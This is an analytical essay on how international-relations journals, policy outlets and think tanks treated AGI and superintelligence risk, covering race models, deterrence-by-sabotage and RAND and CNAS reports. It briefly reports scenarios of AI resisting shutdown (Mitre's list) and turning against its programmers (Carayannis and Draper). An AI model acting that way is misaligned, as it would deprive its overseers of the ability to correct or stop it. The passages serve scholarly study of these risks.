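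Bayes' rule also shows why people who see the same evidence can go on disagreeing. Under the rule, a person updates their odds on a claim by multiplying them by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To move from 0.38 per cent to 3 per cent, the median superforecaster of 2022 would have needed evidence about eight times as likely in a world heading for extinction by AI as in one that was not. An AI system escaping from a test might be strong evidence to someone who thinks such escapes lead to disaster, but almost no evidence to someone who expects engineers to learn from them.

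A sceptic can look for a base rate in a wider group of cases. *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, published by the political scientist Ian Bremmer's company GZERO Media, compares the alarm about AI with earlier panics, such as those over printing and radio. But the base rate depends on which cases are counted. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2). If the trials are ten great technologies, none of which killed everyone, the chance that the next one will is about 8 per cent. If they are a thousand inventions of all kinds, it is about 0.1 per cent. The rule also treats every technology as equally dangerous, and hardly anyone believes that radio is as dangerous as AGI. Nor can the historical record include a correct warning of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

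Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that discussion of existential risk from AI rests on tacit and speculative premises and distracts from regulating present harms. They would rather study how societies use and control AI than the worst thing it might do. Such research could also help estimate the chance of a disaster by showing which safeguards fail in practice.

Gunitsky also doubts the odds because the danger depends on whether people keep AI under control year after year. If the chance of disaster were 0.5 per cent each year, the total over twenty years would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰). Halving the yearly chance would roughly halve the total. An estimate of extinction risk is therefore partly a forecast of what governments and companies will do, and political scientists may know more about that than AI researchers do.

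In an earlier version of his post, Gunitsky called the figures "insanely high" but added that their false precision didn't make the danger unreal. He thinks the consequences are so large that the danger would be worth discussing even if the odds were minuscule. On this reasoning, an IR scholar could write about how states would respond to a threat to the whole species without giving any odds.

### Whether the distrust kept papers on AGI out

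The claim that referees rejected papers on AGI for making forecasts is an inference, because Gaddis, Tetlock and Gunitsky did not write about how referees handled manuscripts on AGI. Gaddis judged published theories, Tetlock scored experts' forecasts, and Gunitsky described what his colleagues study.

Some published evidence makes the inference plausible. Van Evera's advice against predictive dissertations probably reached some students who later became referees, and Horowitz left AGI out of his article partly because experts disagreed about when it would arrive. But in both cases, doubts about forecasting affected what scholars chose to write, before referees were involved.

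Other evidence counts against it, since the editors and referees of a core journal were evidently still willing to publish bold forecasts. In 1990 *International Security* published John Mearsheimer's "Back to the Future", which predicted that Europe would become more prone to war once the Cold War ended. In the spring of 1993, one issue after Gaddis's attack on the discipline's forecasts, the journal published Christopher Layne's "The Unipolar Illusion", which predicted that other great powers would catch up with the United States between 2000 and 2010. That deadline is as definite as most deadlines predicted for AGI.

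Mearsheimer and Layne both reasoned from realist theory, which their referees knew well, and predicted that states would do what they had done before. A forecast about AGI begins with a claim about computer science. A referee could reject it because it is a forecast, or accept forecasts in general but doubt that AI will speed up AI research. Leaving out the date might satisfy the first objection, but the second would call for evidence from AI laboratories.

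## Journals outside the core that published superintelligence strategy, 2013 to 2022

Between 2013 and 2022, most of the people who could defend a claim about the future of computer science worked outside international relations. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher and Stuart Armstrong a mathematician, and both belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Neither was seeking tenure in a politics department, so neither needed an article in *International Organization*, and neither seems to have said publicly that he submitted one. They and others who wrote about superintelligence and world politics published in journals of public policy, technology and futures studies, or in edited books.

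### What the outlets accept

Global Policy's *Editorial Statement* (2014) defines the journal's field by six subjects, beginning with "globally relevant risks and collective action problems". A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain from cooperation but each does better by leaving the effort to others. The editors expect most papers to come from economics, law, politics and IR but are open to any discipline. Editorial board members act as referees, so a paper on superintelligence could go to an economist or a lawyer as easily as to a specialist on war. The statement's sample topics include nanotechnology and Antarctica but not AI. IR scholars respected the journal from the start, and Robert Keohane praised it as "an important step toward coherent thinking with a global perspective".

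AI & Society, which dates from 1987, is even more open to the subject. In about 2024, the aims on its website mentioned existential risk and invited work on "over-the-horizon issues", though the wording may have been different a decade earlier. Its Open Forum section accepts "strategic ideas" as well as research, and referees read these papers too. Authors propose reviewers when they submit, so someone writing about superintelligence can suggest people who already take the idea seriously, although the editors may choose others.

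In its *Notes for Reviewers*, AI & Society says that papers may challenge existing orthodoxies, but it also asks whether the author has applied the method in a practical setting and evaluated the findings. Nobody writing about superintelligence could have done this, so referees who recommended such papers must have considered the question optional. More recently, the journal has asked that research articles be "empirically strong", which is closer to what IR referees want.

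*Futures* and *Foresight* specialise in the study of the future, so contributors don't have to justify writing about events that haven't happened. In 2018 *Futures* published a special issue on catastrophic and existential risk, in which Shahar Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes by the systems they would damage, how they would spread and why people might fail to prevent them. In 2019 *Foresight* published an article by Seth Baum, Armstrong and many co-authors on the long-term paths civilisation might take, including catastrophe and radical technological transformation. Referees at both journals are probably futures researchers, who can judge a scenario but may know little about deterrence.

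The editor of an edited book usually invites the chapters and may be their main reviewer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a mostly technical volume that also contains chapters on war and world politics. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn published *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) as a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on the ethics of AI. They asked what would distinguish a world on the verge of superintelligence and which considerations policymakers should therefore weigh more heavily. Dafoe came to the subject from political science.

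### Bostrom's articles in Global Policy

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the entire future of humanity. In an interview with Global Policy, Bostrom explained that this includes extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. A world tyranny that could never be overthrown might therefore qualify even if nobody died in establishing it, and so could a decisive strategic advantage in the hands of a cruel government.

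Bostrom argues for making such risks a priority by estimating how many future lives are at stake. If the earth can support at least a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. He concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should generally maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok.

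The conclusion depends heavily on counting people who don't yet exist. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction in risk saves 80 lives in expectation. The conclusion also assumes that someone can tell whether a policy reduces the risk by such a tiny amount. Gunitsky's complaint about false precision would apply even more strongly to that judgment than to the odds of doom.

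Bostrom told his interviewer that existential risk "has never happened in all of human history", so he had no cases to offer a referee. But he was arguing about what people ought to do, which did not require historical cases. His argument also suited the journal, because he treated reducing existential risk as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, and the editorial statement lists providing such goods among the journal's topics. He said much less about how rival states would behave.

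His next article there, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), was closer to strategy. OpenAI had launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research, and Bostrom asked whether such openness was good for the world. He found its short-term effects mostly beneficial. In the longer term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably help, whereas openness about source code and science could make the race to develop advanced AI closer. Developers in a close race may be unable to win if they use any safety method that delays them or limits their system's performance.

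Suppose a company is six months ahead and needs three months to test its system properly. It can run the tests and still finish first. If it publishes its code and its lead falls to one month, it must skip most of the tests or lose the race. Bostrom notes that the decision to accept that danger may depend partly on whether someone wants to benefit the present generation or gives equal weight to future generations. People who are old or ill might prefer a faster and riskier race if they expect AI to produce cures.

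### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models the danger of a close race mathematically. It came out as a technical report in 2013 and in *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than skimping on safety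 does.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, whose capabilities turn out to be 0.6 and 0.4.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is 0.5 here. The more capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

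If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is half its capability in this example. The safety levels are then 0.3 and 0.2. The more capable team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its lead, *Δ*, is only 0.2. When the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by going below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the rival, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

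The table applies their formulas to the average over all possible capabilities.

| Situation | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

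Lower enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The race model's result on information should interest IR scholars most. Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind takes more risks. In his 1995 article in *International Organization*, Fearon argued that states sometimes fight because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. If so, better information should make war less likely. Inspectors who told two governments how advanced each other's AI was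 might therefore ease their fears of attack but also lead them to rush development.

But the model leaves out most of what states can do. A government that is losing a race could steal its rival's software, bomb its data centres or offer it something in return for slowing down, but the teams in the model can do none of these things. A losing team also gets no second chance. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, although some leaders in an ideological conflict might feel that way. They suggest merging teams and building trust to reduce the danger, but present these as ideas to pursue only if the results hold in more realistic models.

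### Offensive realism and a peace treaty

Bostrom had proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Maurizio Tinnirello, then at a university in Bogotá, questioned hopes of this kind in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, a chapter in Yampolskiy's book. He used offensive realism, an IR theory, to explain why states might refuse to build trust in an insecure world.

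Offensive realism is John Mearsheimer's theory that states seek as much power as they can get. In an anarchy, states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so each is safest when it is stronger than all the others. A government that accepted this reasoning would not slow its AI programme in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same. Mearsheimer thought no state was likely to dominate the world, because armies can't easily conquer other great powers across oceans, but he made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. AGI that could find every enemy missile would give a state that superiority, so the claim that AGI could bring a decisive advantage fits his theory with little change.

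The theory is less useful for analyzing loss of control. An offensive realist assumes that a state controls the power it builds, but a state that builds a system it can't control has made itself less secure. If leaders on both sides understood this, even selfish ones might want an agreement.

Elias Carayannis, of George Washington University, and John Draper, of the Center for Global Nonkilling in Honolulu, proposed a peace treaty in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk* (2022). They distinguish a war in which a state uses superintelligence to dominate the world from one in which the superintelligence fights for itself. They cite Horowitz's 2018 article for the idea that the first state with AGI could lock in its supremacy, although Horowitz had set AGI aside in it.

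Carayannis and Draper also argue that rivalry between states could make AI safety work fail. If engineers build a system to serve everyone's interests, the government that owns it may order them to change its goals so that it serves one country. Carayannis and Draper think that this interference could leave the system with inconsistent goals and make it distrust its programmers, and that a system taught to fight for one state could later turn against that state too.

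Carayannis and Draper's proposed treaty would commit its members not to declare or wage war on one another and would refer breaches to the United Nations. It would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. An optional protocol covers civil wars, and a companion convention would ban cyberweapons and any weapon based on AGI or superintelligence. Carayannis and Draper hope that the treaty would make governments less afraid of one another, and so less likely to attack a country close to building superintelligence. They also hope that a superintelligence would read it as evidence that humanity wants peace, and they suggest inviting the system to sign.

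Carayannis and Draper draw on Giovanni Mantilla's archival research on the 1949 Geneva Conventions to explain why anyone would comply. Mantilla found that the British and American governments joined partly from self-interest and partly because they wanted other countries to regard them as civilised. This is good evidence about British and American officials, but it doesn't show whether a machine would care what others thought of it, and a superintelligence strong enough to dominate the world would need nobody's approval. Carayannis and Draper concede that much of humanity has little hope if the system sees the world as a pure realist does.

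The treaty also has a more ordinary weakness. The article predicts that world opinion will turn against a state that breaks the treaty "once detected", but a secret AI programme could succeed before anyone detected it. The UN Charter already restricts the use of force, and another promise might not deter a government willing to violate the Charter. An IR referee would probably have pressed both points, but the article appeared in the Open Forum section of AI & Society, where it didn't have to satisfy one.

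### Nathan Sears and existential security

Nathan Sears did work inside the discipline, and earned a doctorate in political science at the University of Toronto, where Gunitsky teaches. His articles are an exception to Gunitsky's remark that almost nobody in the field asked about threats to the whole human species. He began with a conventional subject, neoclassical realism, which adds domestic politics to the realist account of power. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) list his 2017 article on it in their tribute to him.

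*Existential security* (Sears 2020), published in Global Policy, deals with threats that arise from human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Sears argues that the two established frameworks for security policy, national security and human security, suit such threats poorly, and that national security could even make them worse. For example, a government that builds more nuclear warheads to protect its citizens may increase the danger to everyone, including those citizens. As an alternative, he proposes existential security, which aims to protect humankind.

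He followed this with "International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats" in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2021. Like *International Studies Quarterly*, that journal belongs to the International Studies Association, so it is one of the discipline's own, though not one of its four leading journals. In his doctoral research, according to Global Policy's *Two meetings*, he asked why great powers fail to deal with existential risks. He called his answer a theory of macrosecuritisation failure. In IR, securitisation is the process by which leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies emergency measures. Macrosecuritisation is the same process for threats to groups larger than a state, such as all of humanity. Sears died in 2023, on the day he presented the finished theory at the association's conference in Montréal.

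We can only infer why Nathan Sears succeeded, but his subject gave him several advantages. Security scholars had argued for decades about whether policy should protect states or people, so referees knew the debate he was joining. He could also study how governments had dealt with real dangers, and he didn't have to predict when AGI would arrive. His article in *Global Policy* lists AGI alongside nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and climate change, so a referee who thought AGI was a fantasy could disregard that example and still recommend the article.

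A referee could have treated the discussion of general AI in Ayoub and Payne's 2016 article the same way. The two cases suggest that IR referees would accept AGI as part of a broader argument, but don't show that they would have accepted an article that depended on it.

Other scholars responded to Sears, mostly without discussing AGI. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with bringing the study of existential risk into IR and security studies. They object that the field treats risks too much as objective facts and pays little attention to social theory. In their subtitle, they ask whether existential security would safeguard humanity or globalise power. This is a serious problem for any policy on behalf of all humankind, because some government or organisation must decide what humankind needs. A state with a decisive advantage in AI could claim to be protecting the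 species while imposing its will on everyone else. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, published in the *Journal of International Political Theory*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons.

### Speed and readers

Journals outside the core could accept papers quickly. AI & Society received Carayannis and Draper's manuscript on 24 October 2021 and accepted it 52 days later. The journal has reported a median of nine days from submission to first decision, though that figure presumably includes papers the editors rejected at once. Other work took much longer to reach print. Draper posted an early version of *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to Constrain Risk* (2020) on the online forum LessWrong, asking for comments, 21 months before the article appeared. Armstrong and colleagues waited about three years between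 their report and the journal version, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn waited about four between their first draft and the book. In all these cases the text was already online, so people who followed the subject could read it without waiting for the published version.

The greater benefit of publishing outside the core journals was that authors could assume AGI and discuss its consequences. But they missed criticism from specialists on war. A good IR referee might have asked Armstrong and colleagues to let the losing team attack the winner in their model, which would have made it more useful to IR scholars.

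The evidence about who read these articles is weak. EconPapers, an index that mainly covers economics, listed 14 citations of Bostrom's openness article in late 2025. In a related index, the works that cite *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* include studies of asteroids, population policy and the effective altruism movement, so the article had readers in several fields. Neither index covers IR well enough to show how many readers were IR scholars. Rendall and colleagues rely on Bostrom's book for the claim of decisive advantage and cite neither of his Global Policy articles for it. A count of citations in the four leading IR journals would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

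## Magazines and think tanks as the main outlets after 2023

After the release of ChatGPT, officials soon wanted to know how advanced AI would affect world politics. In the summer of 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* that a year earlier no world leader he met had raised AI, and that now all of them did. Policy magazines and think tanks could publish responses within weeks or months, and many of the best-known arguments about AGI since then have appeared in these outlets or on their authors' own websites.

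### How magazines and think tanks select

The editors of *Foreign Affairs* commission many of their essays and also consider unsolicited ones. They judge themselves whether an argument is clear, timely and likely to interest officials, and a well-known author probably has an advantage. An essay needs no dataset and can start in an imagined future. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023) opens in 2035, when AI systems run hospitals and airlines. A referee at a core IR journal might have asked what evidence that opening provided.

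Think tanks often choose the subject and the author before the writing begins. RAND publishes commentary only by its own researchers, according to its *Press Room*, but it invites outsiders to write longer papers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers written for RAND and Perry World House, several of them by IR scholars. The editors did not ask contributors to use a common definition of AGI, and they presented the papers as submitted, apart from formatting and light editing.

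A scholar who writes for a core journal spends months on a paper that the editors will probably reject, whereas one invited by a think tank can expect publication before starting to write. If the invitation was to write about AGI, the scholar can also take its existence as a premise.

### RAND's review and a journal's

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* date from 1997 and were last updated in 2022. They commit RAND researchers to engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. A journal referee would be familiar with some of the requirements, such as sound methods and a clear account of data and assumptions, but not with others. Relevance includes being timely and "actionable", and engagement means consulting the people who will use the research. The definition of rigor allows "tried-and-true methods, new ideas, or experimentation",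 so a scenario about AGI could meet it without any historical cases.

According to a job advertisement for the RAND division that studies AGI, staff get approval from a report's authors, its reviewers, the division's managers and a quality assurance manager before publication, and they arrange payment for outside reviewers. RAND's standards do not specify how many reviewers read a report or who chooses them.

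| | Core IR journal | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The author | Researchers, clients or donors |
| When review starts | After the author submits a manuscript | At the start of the project |
| Who reviews | Editors and outside referees | Experts inside and outside RAND |
| Who approves publication | Editors | Reviewers, managers and a quality assurance manager |

RAND's stated commitments to peer review also differ between its series. It promises "rigorous peer review" for every research report, in a description that also appears with work unrelated to AGI, such as *Getting More of What You Need* (Greenfield, Werber and colleagues, 2024). One report in that series is about AGI, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, in which Pavel, Ke and colleagues set out scenarios they consider perhaps unlikely but significant. Most of RAND's other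 strategic arguments about AGI appear in a series called Expert Insights, which RAND describes as offering "perspectives on timely policy issues", with no mention of peer review. These include the Perry World House volume and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient instead of trying to win a race. These papers may have been reviewed, since RAND's *Research Integrity* promises quality assurance for all research products, but readers can't assume that they went through the same review as a research report.

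Other organisations that advise governments differ in how independent their reviewers must be. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, send every draft to experts who didn't write it, and one or two outsiders then judge whether the authors have dealt with the comments. The website On Think Tanks describes a formal review model in which reviewers also check that a product matches the contract or grant. In a report on AI preparedness, CNAS (2025) thanked twelve people by name for comments on drafts, including Paul Scharre, its own executive vice president. Such readers may be excellent critics, but an acknowledgment doesn't show what they objected to or whether the authors changed anything.

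### From world order to a race

The early essays in *Foreign Affairs* were more about AI in general than about AGI. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued that AI would shift the balance of power and that it "threatens the status of nation-states" as the main actors in world politics. They expected technology companies to gain much of that power. The two men wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an understanding between the United States and China, and a board that could respond to AI crises as central bankers respond to financial ones. Suleyman was then running an AI company, so he was proposing rules for his own industry. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in the same magazine that Washington and Beijing should begin talks on AI and learn from nuclear arms control.

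Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder argument in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay published online in June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best systems was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added about the same, which together multiply effective computing power by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years. By his comparison, a similar increase had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child to that of a good secondary-school pupil. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

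Aschenbrenner thought an intelligence explosion would come next, in which millions of copies of an AGI, working on AI research, could achieve ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal at least five years of progress at the earlier pace. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war, since an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons defeated Iraq with few losses. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets from China, and predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

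The example of Iraq supports only part of this conclusion. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show that a state with a lead of a few decades could safely attack a nuclear power. The coalition had also bought and tested its weapons over many years, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leading state turning new software into weapons quickly. He disclosed that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in the subject. No editor or referee had to approve the essay.

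### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They too posted it themselves. They accepted that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, and inferred that rivals would try to prevent this. A government that saw another close to success could steal the other's secrets, corrupt its software, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

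Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They thought it already existed and that governments should make it more stable. For example, governments could agree on which projects would provoke sabotage, and companies could build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their strategy also included keeping advanced AI and its chips away from terrorists and making American industry less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

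Whether a government would attack depends on how it estimates the risks of domination and nuclear war. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination, and that sabotage would cut this to 5 per cent. If sabotage also adds a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that the government fears as much as domination, it makes the government less safe. If the chance of domination were 80 per cent, the same attack would lower it by 40 points and look worthwhile. The threat is therefore credible mainly between governments that already believe in decisive strategic advantage.

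Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a reply within about two weeks. They questioned the comparison with the Cold War because under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, whereas under this proposal it would attack first, over a technology that has not yet harmed it. Later that year, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that governments can't see one another's progress well enough. They might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needs no new data centre, or attack a project that was nowhere near success. Hendrycks and a colleague replied in the same magazine that deterrence was still the best option.

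Schmidt's emphasis soon changed. By August he and Selina Xu were arguing in the *New York Times* that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think AGI is dangerous and still want more attention paid to ordinary uses of AI.

### Assuming AGI and reasoning from there

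RAND gave officials a list of problems instead of a single forecast. Jim Mitre, who leads its global risks division, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) says AGI's arrival is uncertain but plausible enough to plan for. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers.

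Mitre's five problems are these:

- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to reply with one of its own.
- AGI might gradually change the balance of power, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own and resist being switched off.
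- The race to build it might cause a war, even if governments are wrong about what it can do.

The list covers both decisive advantage and loss of control, but Mitre gave no odds for either. He mostly advised officials to prepare by understanding the technology, trying it out in secure settings, and planning for contingencies such as losing control of an AI system or finding that China had moved ahead.

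The most systematic use of this approach is CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. The report makes no judgement about whether AGI will arrive. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then works out the consequences through what it calls "informed speculation", based on the history of US-China competition. It lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control and political effects at home and abroad. It then divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it.

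CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. For example, an AGI might design an excellent submarine that still took a shipyard ten years to build. CNAS also doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as American companies are, although the goal is becoming more important in Beijing.

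Some of the recommendations are hard to combine. CNAS advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, hold an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS accepts that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension, but a Chinese official who read all three proposals might doubt the purpose of the diplomacy. The phases also assume that someone can tell when AGI has arrived, though CNAS admits that its emergence may be neither sudden nor observable.

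### The sceptics in the same outlets

Magazines and think tanks also published strong criticism of these ideas, and the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, did so before most of the works above appeared. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that the case for urgency assumes more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, which may not happen. Companies could run out of good training text or willing investors. Even if the trend continues, he doubts that statistical methods could reproduce the full range of human intelligence. Systems at the time invented facts and failed in unfamiliar situations.

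O'Shaughnessy worries mainly about how belief in superintelligence would affect policy. He asks whether it diverts attention from existing problems. AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House, for example, applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about products already on sale. He also asks whether it could justify measures such as stricter limits on China's access to chips, which could worsen relations between the great powers, or licences that small companies would struggle to obtain. Finally, he asks who is left out if officials treat AI as a matter of national security, because they then discuss it in places such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have little access.

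Some of his technical evidence is now out of date. He noted in September 2023 that heavy investment in self-driving vehicles had not paid off, but companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities. He also credited AI's scientific discoveries to the researchers who framed the problems, but that is harder to argue for OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations. His questions about policy don't depend on these examples. A licence requirement could still exclude small companies even if superintelligence were near, though a government that believed it was near might accept that.

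Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reaches a similar conclusion about priorities, granting that extreme risks are possible but putting more urgent harms first. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, disputes the predicted dates for AGI. It notes that even AGI ten years after 2027 would be far ahead of the average forecast of surveyed AI researchers, who put a 50 per cent chance on full automation of labour in the next century. The forecast probably comes from the 2023 survey in which researchers gave 2047 for automating nearly all tasks but much later dates for whole occupations, so both sides can cite it.

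Michael Horowitz, who had set AGI aside in his 2018 article, returned to it in September 2025 with "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University. They describe the claim that AGI would give a decisive advantage fairly, then reply that existing systems have serious limitations and that superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent, although AI keeps improving.

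Horowitz and Kahn fear that the United States will neglect existing AI in pursuit of superintelligence while China puts ordinary AI into its factories, offices and armed forces. They want the US government and industry to adopt current systems faster, in line with Horowitz's older adoption capacity theory.

Their advice would partly hold even if they are wrong about dates, because an army that has learned to use today's AI should find it easier to use AGI. CNAS assumes AGI and also concludes that application matters more than invention alone. Aschenbrenner could answer that this assumes too much time to adapt. If the leading country made ten years of progress in one, a rival with better-trained staff officers might never get the chance to benefit from their training. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, which no theory of military adoption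 can settle.

Horowitz thought the subject was worth studying. He co-edited the Perry World House volume on the AGI race, which RAND published in the same month as his essay.

### Official interest and money

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave authors another reason to write in November 2024, when it put a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI first among its recommendations to Congress. It recommended that the government sign long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies and give their supplies priority as a matter of national defence. Its definition of AGI was very demanding: AI that equals or exceeds people in all cognitive domains. An official who took the recommendation seriously would need to know what such a system could do in a crisis and how China would react, but the core journals offered little on either question.

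Private donors took an interest before the commission did. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, listed under potential risks from advanced AI. RAND's president could spend it as he chose, and he put it into several programmes, including a new centre on China. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* dates the launch of its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative to that December. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) records a further $6 million for the centre that then housed the initiative, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million. Only part of this money can have paid for work on AGI.

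Government agencies and other clients sponsor most of RAND's research. RAND explains in *How We're Funded* that it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. A think tank can therefore study AGI before any ministry asks it to. The initiative has since become a centre, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe these simulations, in which participants respond to an imagined crisis, such as one that signals a path to transformative AI, in a meeting led by someone playing the National Security Advisor.

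RAND lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the wider division's supporters. RAND says that donors have no influence over findings. But donors still help decide which questions researchers have time to study, and people who fear advanced AI are more likely to fund work on it. CNAS also named Open Philanthropy among its donors of at least 500,000 dollars for the year to September 2023, along with an Air Force office and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. That list is too old to show who paid for *Superpowers and AGI*.

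By September 2026 governments had adopted the vocabulary of superintelligence. Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for AI incidents, though China's statement the next day called the talks an AI dialogue. Four days later, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and an external auditor. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists a paper on American strategy for superintelligence dated 15 September, so officials preparing for the talks could read it at once, while a paper submitted to a journal that day would probably still be waiting for referees.

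### What outside referees could have added

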